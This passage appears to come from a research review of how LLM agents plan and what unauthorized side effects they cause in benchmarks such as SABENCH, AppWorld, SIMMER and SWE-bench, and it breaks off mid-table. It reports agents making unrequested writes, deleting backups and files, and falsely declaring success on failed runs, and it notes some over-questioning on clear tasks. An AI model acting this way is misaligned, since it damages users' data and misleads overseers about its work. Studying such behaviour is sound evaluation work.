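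Early models that reasoned at length before answering still failed often. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cited a 10–12% success rate for OpenAI's o1-preview on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models were not well suited to planning on their own and recommended combining them with traditional planners.

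Results from later models overturned this conclusion. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write the whole plan without tools, and a valid plan of any length counted. These tasks are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

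Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three classical planners tested, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the best of them may well do better.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
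| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld: stack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: carry elevator passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect and transmit data | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by truck | 33 | 30 | 34 |
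| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when random strings replaced the names. In its written reasoning, it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across the other four domains, which it never recognized. GPT-5 depended more on the names, and the number of tasks it solved fell from 205 to 152.

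Language models can therefore now plan, at least when the problem is completely described. Classical planners still need far less computation, often only seconds on a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues add that planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

### Strategies that avoid interactions

In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers. If it builds them from the bottom up, no step undoes an earlier subgoal. This strategy gives the shortest plan on the three-block problem that STRIPS failed on. It also avoids the deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find in general, because every block goes to the table before it goes anywhere else, and it moves no block more than twice.

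The strategy of dismantling everything before rebuilding uses extra moves. Suppose ten blocks form a tower, and the goal is to have the top block on the table and the other nine as they are. One move is enough, but the strategy takes nine moves to dismantle the tower and eight to rebuild it. It also temporarily breaks eight goal conditions that were true at the start. This is harmless with blocks, but an agent that dismantled a working service to rebuild it would cause an outage.

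Simple rules also work in other domains where the model did well. In Spanner, a worker walks a one-way path and cannot go back for a spanner, but picking up every spanner on the way avoids the problem. In Childsnack, some children cannot eat gluten, and making their sandwiches first keeps the gluten-free bread from running out.

Monti and colleagues point out that Sokoban has no such shortcut, because every map is different and moving one box can block a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer Sokoban tasks than the planner, but it also did worse on Miconic, where delivering one passenger never undoes another delivery. The domains also differ in task size and plan length, so these totals can't isolate the effect of interaction.

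### Acting one step at a time

The models in that comparison wrote complete plans, but agents usually choose one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 tasks, ten of which have no solution. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls with a two-gripper robot, delivering packages, balancing server loads and assigning patients to hospital beds.

In 1,200 offline episodes, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In 600 online episodes, an agent used some tools to inspect the state and others to change it. An episode of either kind counted as a failure if it included even one impossible action.

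Acting online should never be harder than planning offline. An agent can use its first four calls to retrieve an overview of the task, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state, which is all the information the offline planner has. It can then write the same plan and carry it out. A plan that is valid offline also works online, because only the agent's own actions change the world and they always have their stated effects.

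The agent also has enough calls to do this. A plan of $n$ actions takes $4 + n + 1$ calls, the last of which declares the task finished. The budget is $\max(20, 3L^*)$ calls, where $L^*$ is the length of the shortest plan. The longest Blocksworld task takes 14 actions, so the agent would use 19 of its 42 calls.

Even so, all four models did worse online. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved with its best method:

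| Model | Offline | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The offline column shows the best result from six prompting methods, and the online column shows the best from three agent designs, which slightly favors the offline results. But a single plain prompt also beat the basic ReAct loop for every model.

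The instructions advised the agents to inspect the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never inspected the state. The lack of inspection cannot explain the whole gap, because the offline planners couldn't inspect anything and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. An agent that does this can easily block a later subgoal, as in the three-block problem.

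Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks, but the published failure categories do not show how often an earlier step had deleted the missing precondition and how often it had never been true.

The 40% figure is also a poor guide to today's agents. All four models are old, and the researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they tested were designed for such models. Many real tools also return an error message after an impossible action and let the agent continue. A test that did the same would have favored the online agents.

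Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where all twelve models did better step by step. GPT-4o answered 57.6% of step-by-step cases and 19.5% of whole-plan cases correctly, while GPT-5 answered 77.4% and 74.5% correctly. But in the step-by-step cases, a model only had to predict the next one to three actions after a history that the researchers supplied, so it never had to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes. Another language model graded the answers, so these scores are also less certain than VAL's.

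In 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, agents recognized only 32 times (8.9%) that the task was impossible. Thirteen of those successes came from one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. Agents declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts.

Newer models seem to do better, although the tasks are not comparable. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 80% of requests with contradictory constraints and 75% of those where the researchers had removed a necessary tool, but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Agents need to be able to refuse because they sometimes cannot fulfill a request without harmful side effects.

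### Errors in tracking effects

To detect a threat, an agent has to know what each action changes. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tested this skill separately from planning. The models received a starting state and up to 19 actions, and answered questions about which actions were possible and what would be true afterwards. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all now old.

Wu and Liu link the errors to the three classical problems about describing actions:

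- *Frame problem.* A model changed facts about objects that the action did not affect, or failed to update objects that it did affect.
- *Ramification problem.* After a block moved from the top of another block to the table, a model recorded that the moved block was clear but missed that the block underneath was now clear too.
- *Qualification problem.* A model invented extra preconditions, or failed to recognize that all the listed ones were met.

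The models' errors match these problems only loosely. In the usual STRIPS description, the action's add list already states that the lower block is clear, so the model overlooked a direct effect. The qualification problem is about real requirements that nobody listed, whereas these models made requirements up. Without counts for each type of error, it is unclear which type is the most common.

Results from the ProRAC method show that models can lose track of a state even when they have the rules. ProRAC calls the model separately for each action and has it write out the complete new state each time. In a domain with crates, trucks and hoists, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole state from 73.7% to 94.7%. But in a domain with a long list of connections between places, its accuracy on such questions fell from 80% to 53.3%.

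### Length, omissions and interaction

Long plans can also fail when there is nothing to undo. In the test by Monti and colleagues, each Sokoban map is a straight corridor with one box and one goal, so the player only has to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B still did worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves. This could be because the models have a small chance of miscounting at each step, and the errors accumulate.

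This is probably not a general limit on plan length, since GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for one of the Miconic tasks in the competition domains. The corridor test may largely measure counting, because the model has to measure a map drawn in text characters and give exactly the right number of moves. Either way, a fair test of subgoal interaction has to keep solution length constant.

Leaving out steps is another cause of failure. Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, gave seven models complete text descriptions of a grid with rooms, doors, keys and other objects. One test asked for a list of subgoals that would accomplish a mission. A program then carried out the list, either exactly as written or with permission to add missing subgoals. The table shows how often three of the models succeeded on the first attempt:

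| Subgoals needed | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2, as written | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| 3–4, as written | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| 5–6, as written | 59% | 19% | 7% |
| 7–9, as written | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| 10 or more, as written | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 or more, with additions | 67% | 70% | 56% |

The program was not given the final goal, so it could succeed only if the model had included the essential subgoals. Malek and colleagues conclude that the order of the subgoals was usually workable and that the models mainly left out steps such as opening doors and clearing blocked paths. In partial-order planning, these omissions would be open conditions rather than threats. The strict scores somewhat exaggerate the problem because the lists also had to follow some of the program's conventions, such as when to drop an object.

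The models were better at predicting the results of actions than at planning which actions to take. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly predicted the final position for 77% of sequences with at least 26 actions, but found a valid route in only 22% of cases that required more than 30 actions. The two tests used different maps, so the comparison is approximate.

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) attributes even fewer failures to subgoals. In this system, one model proposes subgoals for household tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a desk, and a second model carries them out. Bad subgoals caused 2 of 54 failures on familiar types of task and 4 of 68 on new types. This is weak evidence against interaction between subgoals, because if the second model undid an earlier result while pursuing a sensible subgoal, the failure would be counted as an execution error. The models were also small, with at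 most 8 billion parameters, and were trained specifically for these tasks.

None of these studies varies how much the subgoals interact while holding their number fixed. An easy test to build would start with twelve blocks on a table and ask for either six separate pairs or one tower of seven blocks, with the other five left alone. Both goals have six subgoals and a shortest plan of six moves. All 720 orders of the six moves work for the pairs, but only one works for the tower. Using unfamiliar actions with random names would make it harder for a model to rely on knowing that towers are built from the bottom up.

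Prediction 1, that agents undo more subgoals when the subgoals interact, therefore remains untested in its strict form. Indirect evidence suggests that strong models can often avoid conflicts when they have a complete description of the problem and a simple rule gives a safe order. In such cases, the formula's $q$, the chance that one subgoal undoes another, may be close to zero. The prediction is more plausible where no simple rule exists, as in Sokoban, or where an agent acts before it has a complete plan.

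### Hidden failures and unstated conditions

Prediction 3 was that agents may still violate unstated conditions as they get better at planning. The closest test is *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a kitchen simulation with 77 actions, 262 objects and 100 cooking tasks, which take about 27 actions on average. A model reads a plain-language description of the task and writes a complete plan, which a program then executes.

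The program distinguishes two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is an impossible action, such as picking up an egg while already holding a bowl. A latent failure breaks no precondition and produces no error, but spoils the result or creates a hazard. For example, if the cook cuts raw chicken on a board, the program marks the board as contaminated. Vegetables that later touch the board become contaminated too, and the program counts a failure if the cook serves them raw. Another latent failure is leaving the stove on.

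The table shows how many of the 100 plans had at least one failure of each kind. Irreversible failures are latent failures that no later action can repair.

| Model | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 |

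The most common latent failures came from contamination and other conditions that spread between objects. In one plan, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. Handling the bread first would have avoided this, just as reordering two steps can resolve a threat in a planner. But a causal-link planner would detect a threat only if the goal or a later step required clean bread, and recipes seldom include such requirements.

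The results partly support the prediction. The three proprietary models at the top of the table averaged 57% fewer immediate failures per plan than the three open-weight models, but only 40% fewer latent ones. GPT-5.4 had the fewest immediate failures per plan of all six models, yet the most plans with a latent failure. A model's ability to write plans that run therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it avoids latent failures.

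Feedback after each step did not solve the problem either. With the ReAct loop, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator reported impossible actions but not latent failures. Lu and colleagues also suggest that the extra actions in revised plans created more opportunities for contamination.

Another experiment tested two kinds of instruction on GPT-5.4, separately and together. When the model had to track the state before each action, immediate failures fell to 0.69 per plan, while latent failures stayed about the same at 1.13. When it had to check for safety hazards instead, latent failures fell to 0.55 per plan, but immediate failures fell only to 1.57. With both instructions, the number of plans with a latent failure fell from 56 to 17.

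GPT-5.4 evidently knew much of the relevant food hygiene but did not apply it unless prompted. The kitchen is therefore an easier case than those prediction 3 mainly covers, which depend on local facts. An instruction to check for hazards can remind a model that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned.

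## Benchmarks that count unauthorized changes in tool use

The kitchen simulator could count hidden failures because its designers had specified which conditions make food unsafe. Office software has no such rules, and an action like cancelling a meeting is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it. A benchmark therefore has to specify what the user permitted.

Many benchmarks check only that the requested result exists at the end. The tests in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) work this way, so an agent that creates the requested record twice still passes. The researchers therefore reviewed every write request in about 5,800 runs. On 12 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for running company services, one agent's most frequent write created a script that can run arbitrary code on the server.

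Benchmarks can catch extra changes in several ways:

- *Compare the data before and after.* Any difference that the task does not call for counts as a side effect.
- *Test for particular mistakes.* The designer lists changes that must not happen, such as an email to the whole company. This misses mistakes that the designer did not think of.
- *Check every write.* A program compares each write with a list. In *Gaia2* (2026), the list contains the writes that the task requires, and the agent can read as much as it likes. *ARE* (2025), which describes the same checking program, explains that the agent must use each writing tool exactly as often as the list does. Even a harmless extra write therefore fails the run.

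Suppose an agent removes a guest from a meeting by mistake and then adds the guest again. The data before and after may be identical, even though the guest has received two confusing messages. Checking every write would catch both the removal and the re-addition.

### How SABENCH checks a run

SABENCH, the benchmark that *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces, checks every write against a list of what the task permits. If $W$ is the set of successful writes in a run, then

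$$\text{unauthorized writes} = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

$A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the writes that the user authorized. $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows only one kind of bookkeeping, marking a message as read if the agent also replies to it, forwards it or files it. For each write, the program records the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed, and whether anyone outside the workspace can see the result. It ignores reads and failed calls. It checks the goal separately by replaying the writes on a copy of the initial state.

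In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about software timeouts. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system has an open ticket about the same problem. The task permits only one write, a reply to the client, and the goal is met if that reply exists. Four of the eleven models also added an internal comment to the ticket. The replay shows that they met the goal, but the comment was not permitted, so the benchmark classifies their runs as successful with an unauthorized write.

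The 201 tasks come from 47 templates, and each template combines a kind of initial state with a kind of trap. There are four kinds of state:

- *Independent:* the target has no obvious connection to anything else.
- *Dependent:* the target belongs to a structure, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread.
- *Externally reachable:* a change could affect people outside the organization.
- *Cross-tool:* related objects exist in other tools, such as a ticket about the same incident.

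The traps differ in what tempts the agent to go wrong:

| Trap | Example request | Unauthorized write | Runs affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email (two emails fit) | forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | also commenting on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest request for a packet | replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
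| Cascade harm | Move a meeting that external partners attend | sending them unrequested invitations | 6.5% |

### Differences between models

Agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs but made unauthorized writes in 15.2% (337 of 2,211). In half of those 337, someone outside the workspace could see the result.

The models differed much more in their unauthorized writes than in how often they met the goal:

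| Model | Goal met | Unauthorized write | Wrote without asking on ambiguous tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
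| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost exactly as often as GPT-5.4 but made unauthorized writes in three times as many runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest, partly because it was cautious. It did nothing but ask an unnecessary question on 17.3% of tasks with clear requests, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

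On clear requests, unauthorized writes occurred in 85 of the 239 runs that failed to meet the goal (36%) and in 60 of the 1,477 that met it (4.1%). A check of the final goal would therefore have rejected most of the runs with unauthorized writes, but without revealing the damage. Where a clear task permitted at least one write, 70% of the unauthorized writes changed an object that the agent had no permission to change. The rest were extra changes to an object it was allowed to change in some other way.

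### How much depends on the rules

People can dispute a strict list of permissions, as the extra comment on the ticket shows. To test SABENCH's rules, three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 writes from 62 tasks without knowing how SABENCH had classified them. A majority gave a definite answer on 78 writes and agreed with SABENCH on 72 of them. SABENCH had flagged the other six as unauthorized, but the majority considered them authorized. The remaining 28 writes had no definite majority, and almost a quarter of all ratings were "unsure".

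The researchers also recalculated the 15.2% figure under looser rules:

- Forgiving more bookkeeping, such as a comment on a ticket that the agent may already change, removes only 12 of 421 unauthorized writes and leaves the rate at 15.2%.
- Forgiving every extra change to an object that the agent may already change lowers it to 13.3%.
- Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowers it to 7.6%.

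The models rank similarly under all these rules, and ambiguous requests remain the main source of unauthorized changes. If only externally visible changes count, the rate is 27.3% for ambiguous requests and 2.0% for clear ones.

For ambiguous requests, however, SABENCH counts any write before a question as unauthorized, even if the agent guesses correctly. The 38.8% rate therefore measures how often agents fail to ask, rather than how often they forward the wrong email. In a separate check, a majority of people thought a question was necessary for 10 of 13 requests that SABENCH classifies as ambiguous.

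### Linked objects and unclear requests

Prediction 2 was that side effects become more common when an agent's work is linked to other work. At first sight, SABENCH confirms it, because the rate of unauthorized writes is about twice as high in dependent and cross-tool states as in the other two. But the whole difference comes from ambiguous requests:

| State | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | All requests |
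| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 50 of 550 runs (9.1%) | 14 of 132 (10.6%) | 9.4% |
| Externally reachable | 36 of 396 (9.1%) | 22 of 132 (16.7%) | 11.0% |
| Dependent | 30 of 352 (8.5%) | 67 of 88 (76.1%) | 22.1% |
| Cross-tool | 29 of 418 (6.9%) | 89 of 143 (62.2%) | 21.0% |

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives the rates for all requests and for ambiguous ones, and the figures for clear requests can be worked out by subtraction. The counts add up to the 337 runs the paper reports and match the overall rate for clear requests in its appendix, 8.4%. The appendix also has a significance test for the difference between linked and unlinked states, but the test includes the ambiguous requests.

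Ambiguous requests make up about the same share of the dependent and cross-tool tasks (21 of 91) as of the other tasks (24 of 110). But agents handled them much worse when objects were linked, writing without asking in 68% of runs on those 21 tasks, compared with 14% on the other 24. The 21 tasks are a tenth of the benchmark and produced 46% of the runs with unauthorized writes.

One possible reason is that a link can make a request ambiguous in a way that is easy to miss. If a customer's email has a linked ticket, a request to respond could refer to either, and both actions look sensible. But the 21 tasks come from only five templates, with four or five tasks each, so a few unusually confusing requests could explain much of the gap.

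This result counts against the planning account, because recording causal links does not clarify an unclear request. On clear requests, where tracking effects might have helped, agents made no more unauthorized writes in linked states than in unlinked ones.

SABENCH is a weak test of the prediction, though. Its categories overlap, so the externally reachable tasks include the client complaint with its linked ticket. The agents receive the whole initial state in the prompt, so they do not have to discover any links. SABENCH also counts only writes that the agent makes through its own tool calls, whereas the planning account is mainly about effects that an agent does not foresee.

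The runs are also short, limited to 16 steps. Even a long run can make very few changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues count only two among the 98 actions taken by the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner". Still, a request that calls for a single reply leaves little opportunity for one subgoal to undo another, and SABENCH is not designed to measure long-horizon planning.

### Telling agents to ask first

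If ambiguity causes most unauthorized writes, agents should do better when they ask more questions. All the models in SABENCH already had an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests. A further experiment added one of two stricter instructions for three of the models. The *confirmation* instruction told the agent to stop and ask before any external write or any write to an object that the user had not named. The *preview* instruction told it to list all its intended writes before making them.

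The experiment used 115 tasks, consisting of the 45 ambiguous ones and the 70 clear ones with dependent or cross-tool states:

| Model | Instruction | Unauthorized write (115 tasks) | Goal met (70 clear tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 18.3% | 93% |
| | confirmation | 5.2% | 66% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | standard | 25.2% | 90% |
| | confirmation | 12.2% | 67% |
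| | preview | 20.0% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | standard | 24.3% | 96% |
| | confirmation | 7.0% | 74% |
| | preview | 13.0% | 93% |

The confirmation instruction cut unauthorized writes by 52–71%. The paper reports that it also lowered goal completion by 13–17 percentage points over all 115 tasks. But the ambiguous tasks always count as completed, so the entire drop comes from the 70 clear tasks, where completion fell by 21–27 points. Some of this drop is an artifact of the benchmark, which ends the run when the agent asks for confirmation, while a real user could answer "yes" and let the agent finish.

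The preview instruction had a smaller downside, but its effect on unauthorized writes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Neither instruction could block a write, and 5–12% of runs with the confirmation instruction still contained an unauthorized write.

### AppWorld and missing information

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, checked for unintended changes well before SABENCH. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld has 750 tasks and 101 database tables, which hold the data of about 100 simulated users. The tasks are much longer than SABENCH's, averaging 42.5 calls to the apps according to *ACON* (2025). After each run, tests compare the database with its initial state, and the agent passes only if it made all the expected changes and no others.

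Scores have risen quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page lists pass rates of 18% for GPT-4 Turbo, up to 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-4.1, though with different agent designs. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reaches 85.3% on the original tasks. To pass, an agent must complete the request without causing side effects in the simulated apps. A failed run may be incomplete or damaging, and the pass rates do not distinguish the two.

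AppWorld-UL is a harder successor with 516 tasks that the agent cannot reliably complete without consulting the user. In some tasks, the request leaves out a detail. In others, the request is impossible as stated, or the agent needs approval because, for example, a price has risen. Another 210 tasks combine these problems. A language model plays the user and can reveal only the facts on a prepared list. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 48.6%.

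An experiment with GPT-5.5 shows how much of the difficulty comes from missing information:

| Condition | GPT-5.5's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The user refuses to answer | 12.8% |
| The agent has to ask the user | 41.8% |
| The prompt already contains the answers | 78.1% |
| Original AppWorld tasks | 85.3% |

The second figure also requires the agent to ask every necessary question, so it is slightly stricter than the others. Even so, a model that can usually do the work fails much more often when it has to find out what the user wants. In failed runs, agents asked only 37–40% of the necessary questions. They often proceeded as if the request were clear or invented the missing information.

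This is strong evidence that ambiguity can explain failures that might look like poor planning. It does not show how often this happens in practice, because Chen and colleagues deliberately removed information from every task. It also does not explain the 22% of runs that fail even when the agent has all the answers.

### Unstated limits

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list forbidden actions, so the agent has to infer them. In its opening example, three of four coding agents given the same request to tidy up destroyed a file called .env.old.

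Such cases are hard to score with a fixed list of permissions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead uses scoring guidelines that account for how vague the request was and how easily someone could reverse the change. For example, "fix the build" allows the agent more freedom than "fix this test". This is closer to how people judge overreach, but someone has to interpret each run.

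A real experiment closely resembles the invented disk-space example from the planning analysis. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models access to databases for a simulated shop. In one task, the disk was 95% full and the agent had to free space. In another, the user listed the five tables that the application needed and asked the agent to remove anything else. The database also held a backup copy of the orders table, but the list did not include this copy.

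With the databases' default settings, 392 trials across all tasks ended in permanent data loss. In 215 of them, the agent lost only the backup copy. When the user had asked it to remove everything else, the agent was arguably following instructions. A causal-link planner would also have deleted the backup, because no step in either task needed it. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the loss rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

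### Longer business workflows

Three benchmarks test agents on more complicated office work. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other services, and compares the full database before and after each run. A run with any unexplained change scores zero. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) checks for the required data and for certain forbidden changes across 47 simulated apps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, in which agents have to follow company policies and talk to a simulated user. Agents fail a task if they make extra changes.

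| Benchmark | Tasks | Length | Best success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Diff | 224 | at least 5.3 calls on average, range 1–24 | 76% (DeepSeek V3.2) |
| AutomationBench | 600 public, and more private | limit of 50 steps | 9.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Thinkingbox | 507 | 4.4–8.8 actions on average in each domain, at most 19 | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

Agents on AutomationBench commonly failed to find data, skipped items in a list and ignored exact instructions, so these low scores are not evidence that agents undo their own work. The benchmark also deliberately includes misleading records and policies that override one another to make the tasks harder. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%. However, the agents judged their own results poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failures.

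None of the three shows how often an otherwise successful run made an extra change. Thinkingbox comes closest, by sorting failures by their main visible problem. One category covers runs in which the agent changed data successfully but left it in the wrong state, for instance by updating the wrong record. This category made up 27.8% of failures (about 22% of all runs) for o3-pro, an older model, and 2.0% of failures (less than 1% of all runs) for Claude Opus 5.

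Newer models therefore seem to make far fewer plain mistakes of this kind. The comparison is rough because each failed run is counted in only one category. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures are classed as tool problems, where agents failed to recover from errors or continued as if a failed action had worked. Some of those runs may also have left unwanted changes.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of individual attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. SABENCH ran each model once per task, so its results cannot show whether an agent that behaved well would do so every time.

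### Changes that spread by themselves

In most of these benchmarks, a wrong write affects little beyond the record the agent changed. Real company software often has rules that respond to each change by making further changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such rules, using a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 longer workflows that the agent cannot see.

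In their main example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is just high enough for both. Two hidden rules then interact:

1. If an employee has more than three pieces of equipment, the employee's clearance drops by one level.
2. When a clearance changes, the system takes away any equipment that requires a higher level.

The agent's assignment triggers the first rule, which triggers the second, which removes equipment the employee was supposed to have. The tools report only that each assignment succeeded. This is a ramification problem, and planners can detect this kind of interaction if their action descriptions include the rules.

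To test whether the hidden effects caused the agents' failures, Gupta and colleagues ran 50 tasks, averaging 13 steps, in two versions. Agents saw the normal tool responses in both, but in one they also saw a log of every database change that followed each action. The log raised success rates by up to seven times, even though it listed only changes that had already happened and not the rules that caused them.

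This is better evidence for the planning account than anything in SABENCH, because the tasks stayed the same and only the agents' information about effects changed. But it doesn't directly test prediction 2, which is about the links themselves rather than the visibility of effects. A direct test would run the same clear requests with the hidden rules on and off, and count the unauthorized changes in each version.

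## Coding agents that break what already worked

In the ServiceNow experiment, agents did much better when they saw a log of the changes their actions had triggered. Most software projects give programmers similar feedback through tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. If a test passed before a change and fails afterwards, the change has caused a regression, meaning it has broken something that used to work.

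### Tests as recorded conditions

A test records a condition that somebody wanted to keep true. If $S_{i-1}$ is the code before the $i$-th change and $S_i$ is the code after it, the regressions are

$$R_i = \{\, t : t \text{ passes on } S_{i-1} \text{ and fails on } S_i \,\}.$$

Software tests directly measure whether later work has undone a subgoal that was already achieved. The tests for each earlier change show whether it still works, so nobody has to judge what the user would have permitted.

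A causal-link planner predicts from the action descriptions whether a step will violate a protected condition, whereas a coding agent has to edit the code and then run the tests to find out. Projects usually run the tests on a finished change, so the code may stop working partway through as long as it works at the end. This makes a test suite more like Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint than their dont-disturb constraint.

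Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built this idea into SWE-bench, an influential 2024 benchmark whose tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task has two groups of tests, and an edit must pass both. The "fail to pass" tests fail before the edit and check whether it solves the problem. The "pass to pass" tests already pass before the edit and check that it has not broken unrelated code.

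The two groups count towards a single score, so a failed task may be an unsolved problem or a regression. *TDAD* (2026) points out that the leaderboards do not show the "pass to pass" results separately. It also cites a study of 33,000 code changes that agents proposed to projects on GitHub, in which regressions were among the most common reasons for rejection.

SWE-bench scores are no longer a good way to compare leading models. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by people, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and the best model was failing only 19%. The Decoder reports that Claude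 Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had also memorized some of the original fixes during training.

SWE-bench is also of limited use for studying undone subgoals because every task starts from code that human developers wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own changes from earlier tasks.

### Many changes to one codebase

In three benchmarks from 2026, agents keep building on code they have already changed. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts each of its 100 tasks from an old version of a real project. The agents have up to 20 rounds to bring the code up to a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each round, an "architect" agent examines the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code.

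*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses larger steps. It groups the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, each with one functional purpose, and records the dependencies between them. Its main score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids regressions.

The third benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of only three changes each, drawn from 50 Python projects. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code the agent had left behind. They tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

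| Benchmark | Successive changes | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
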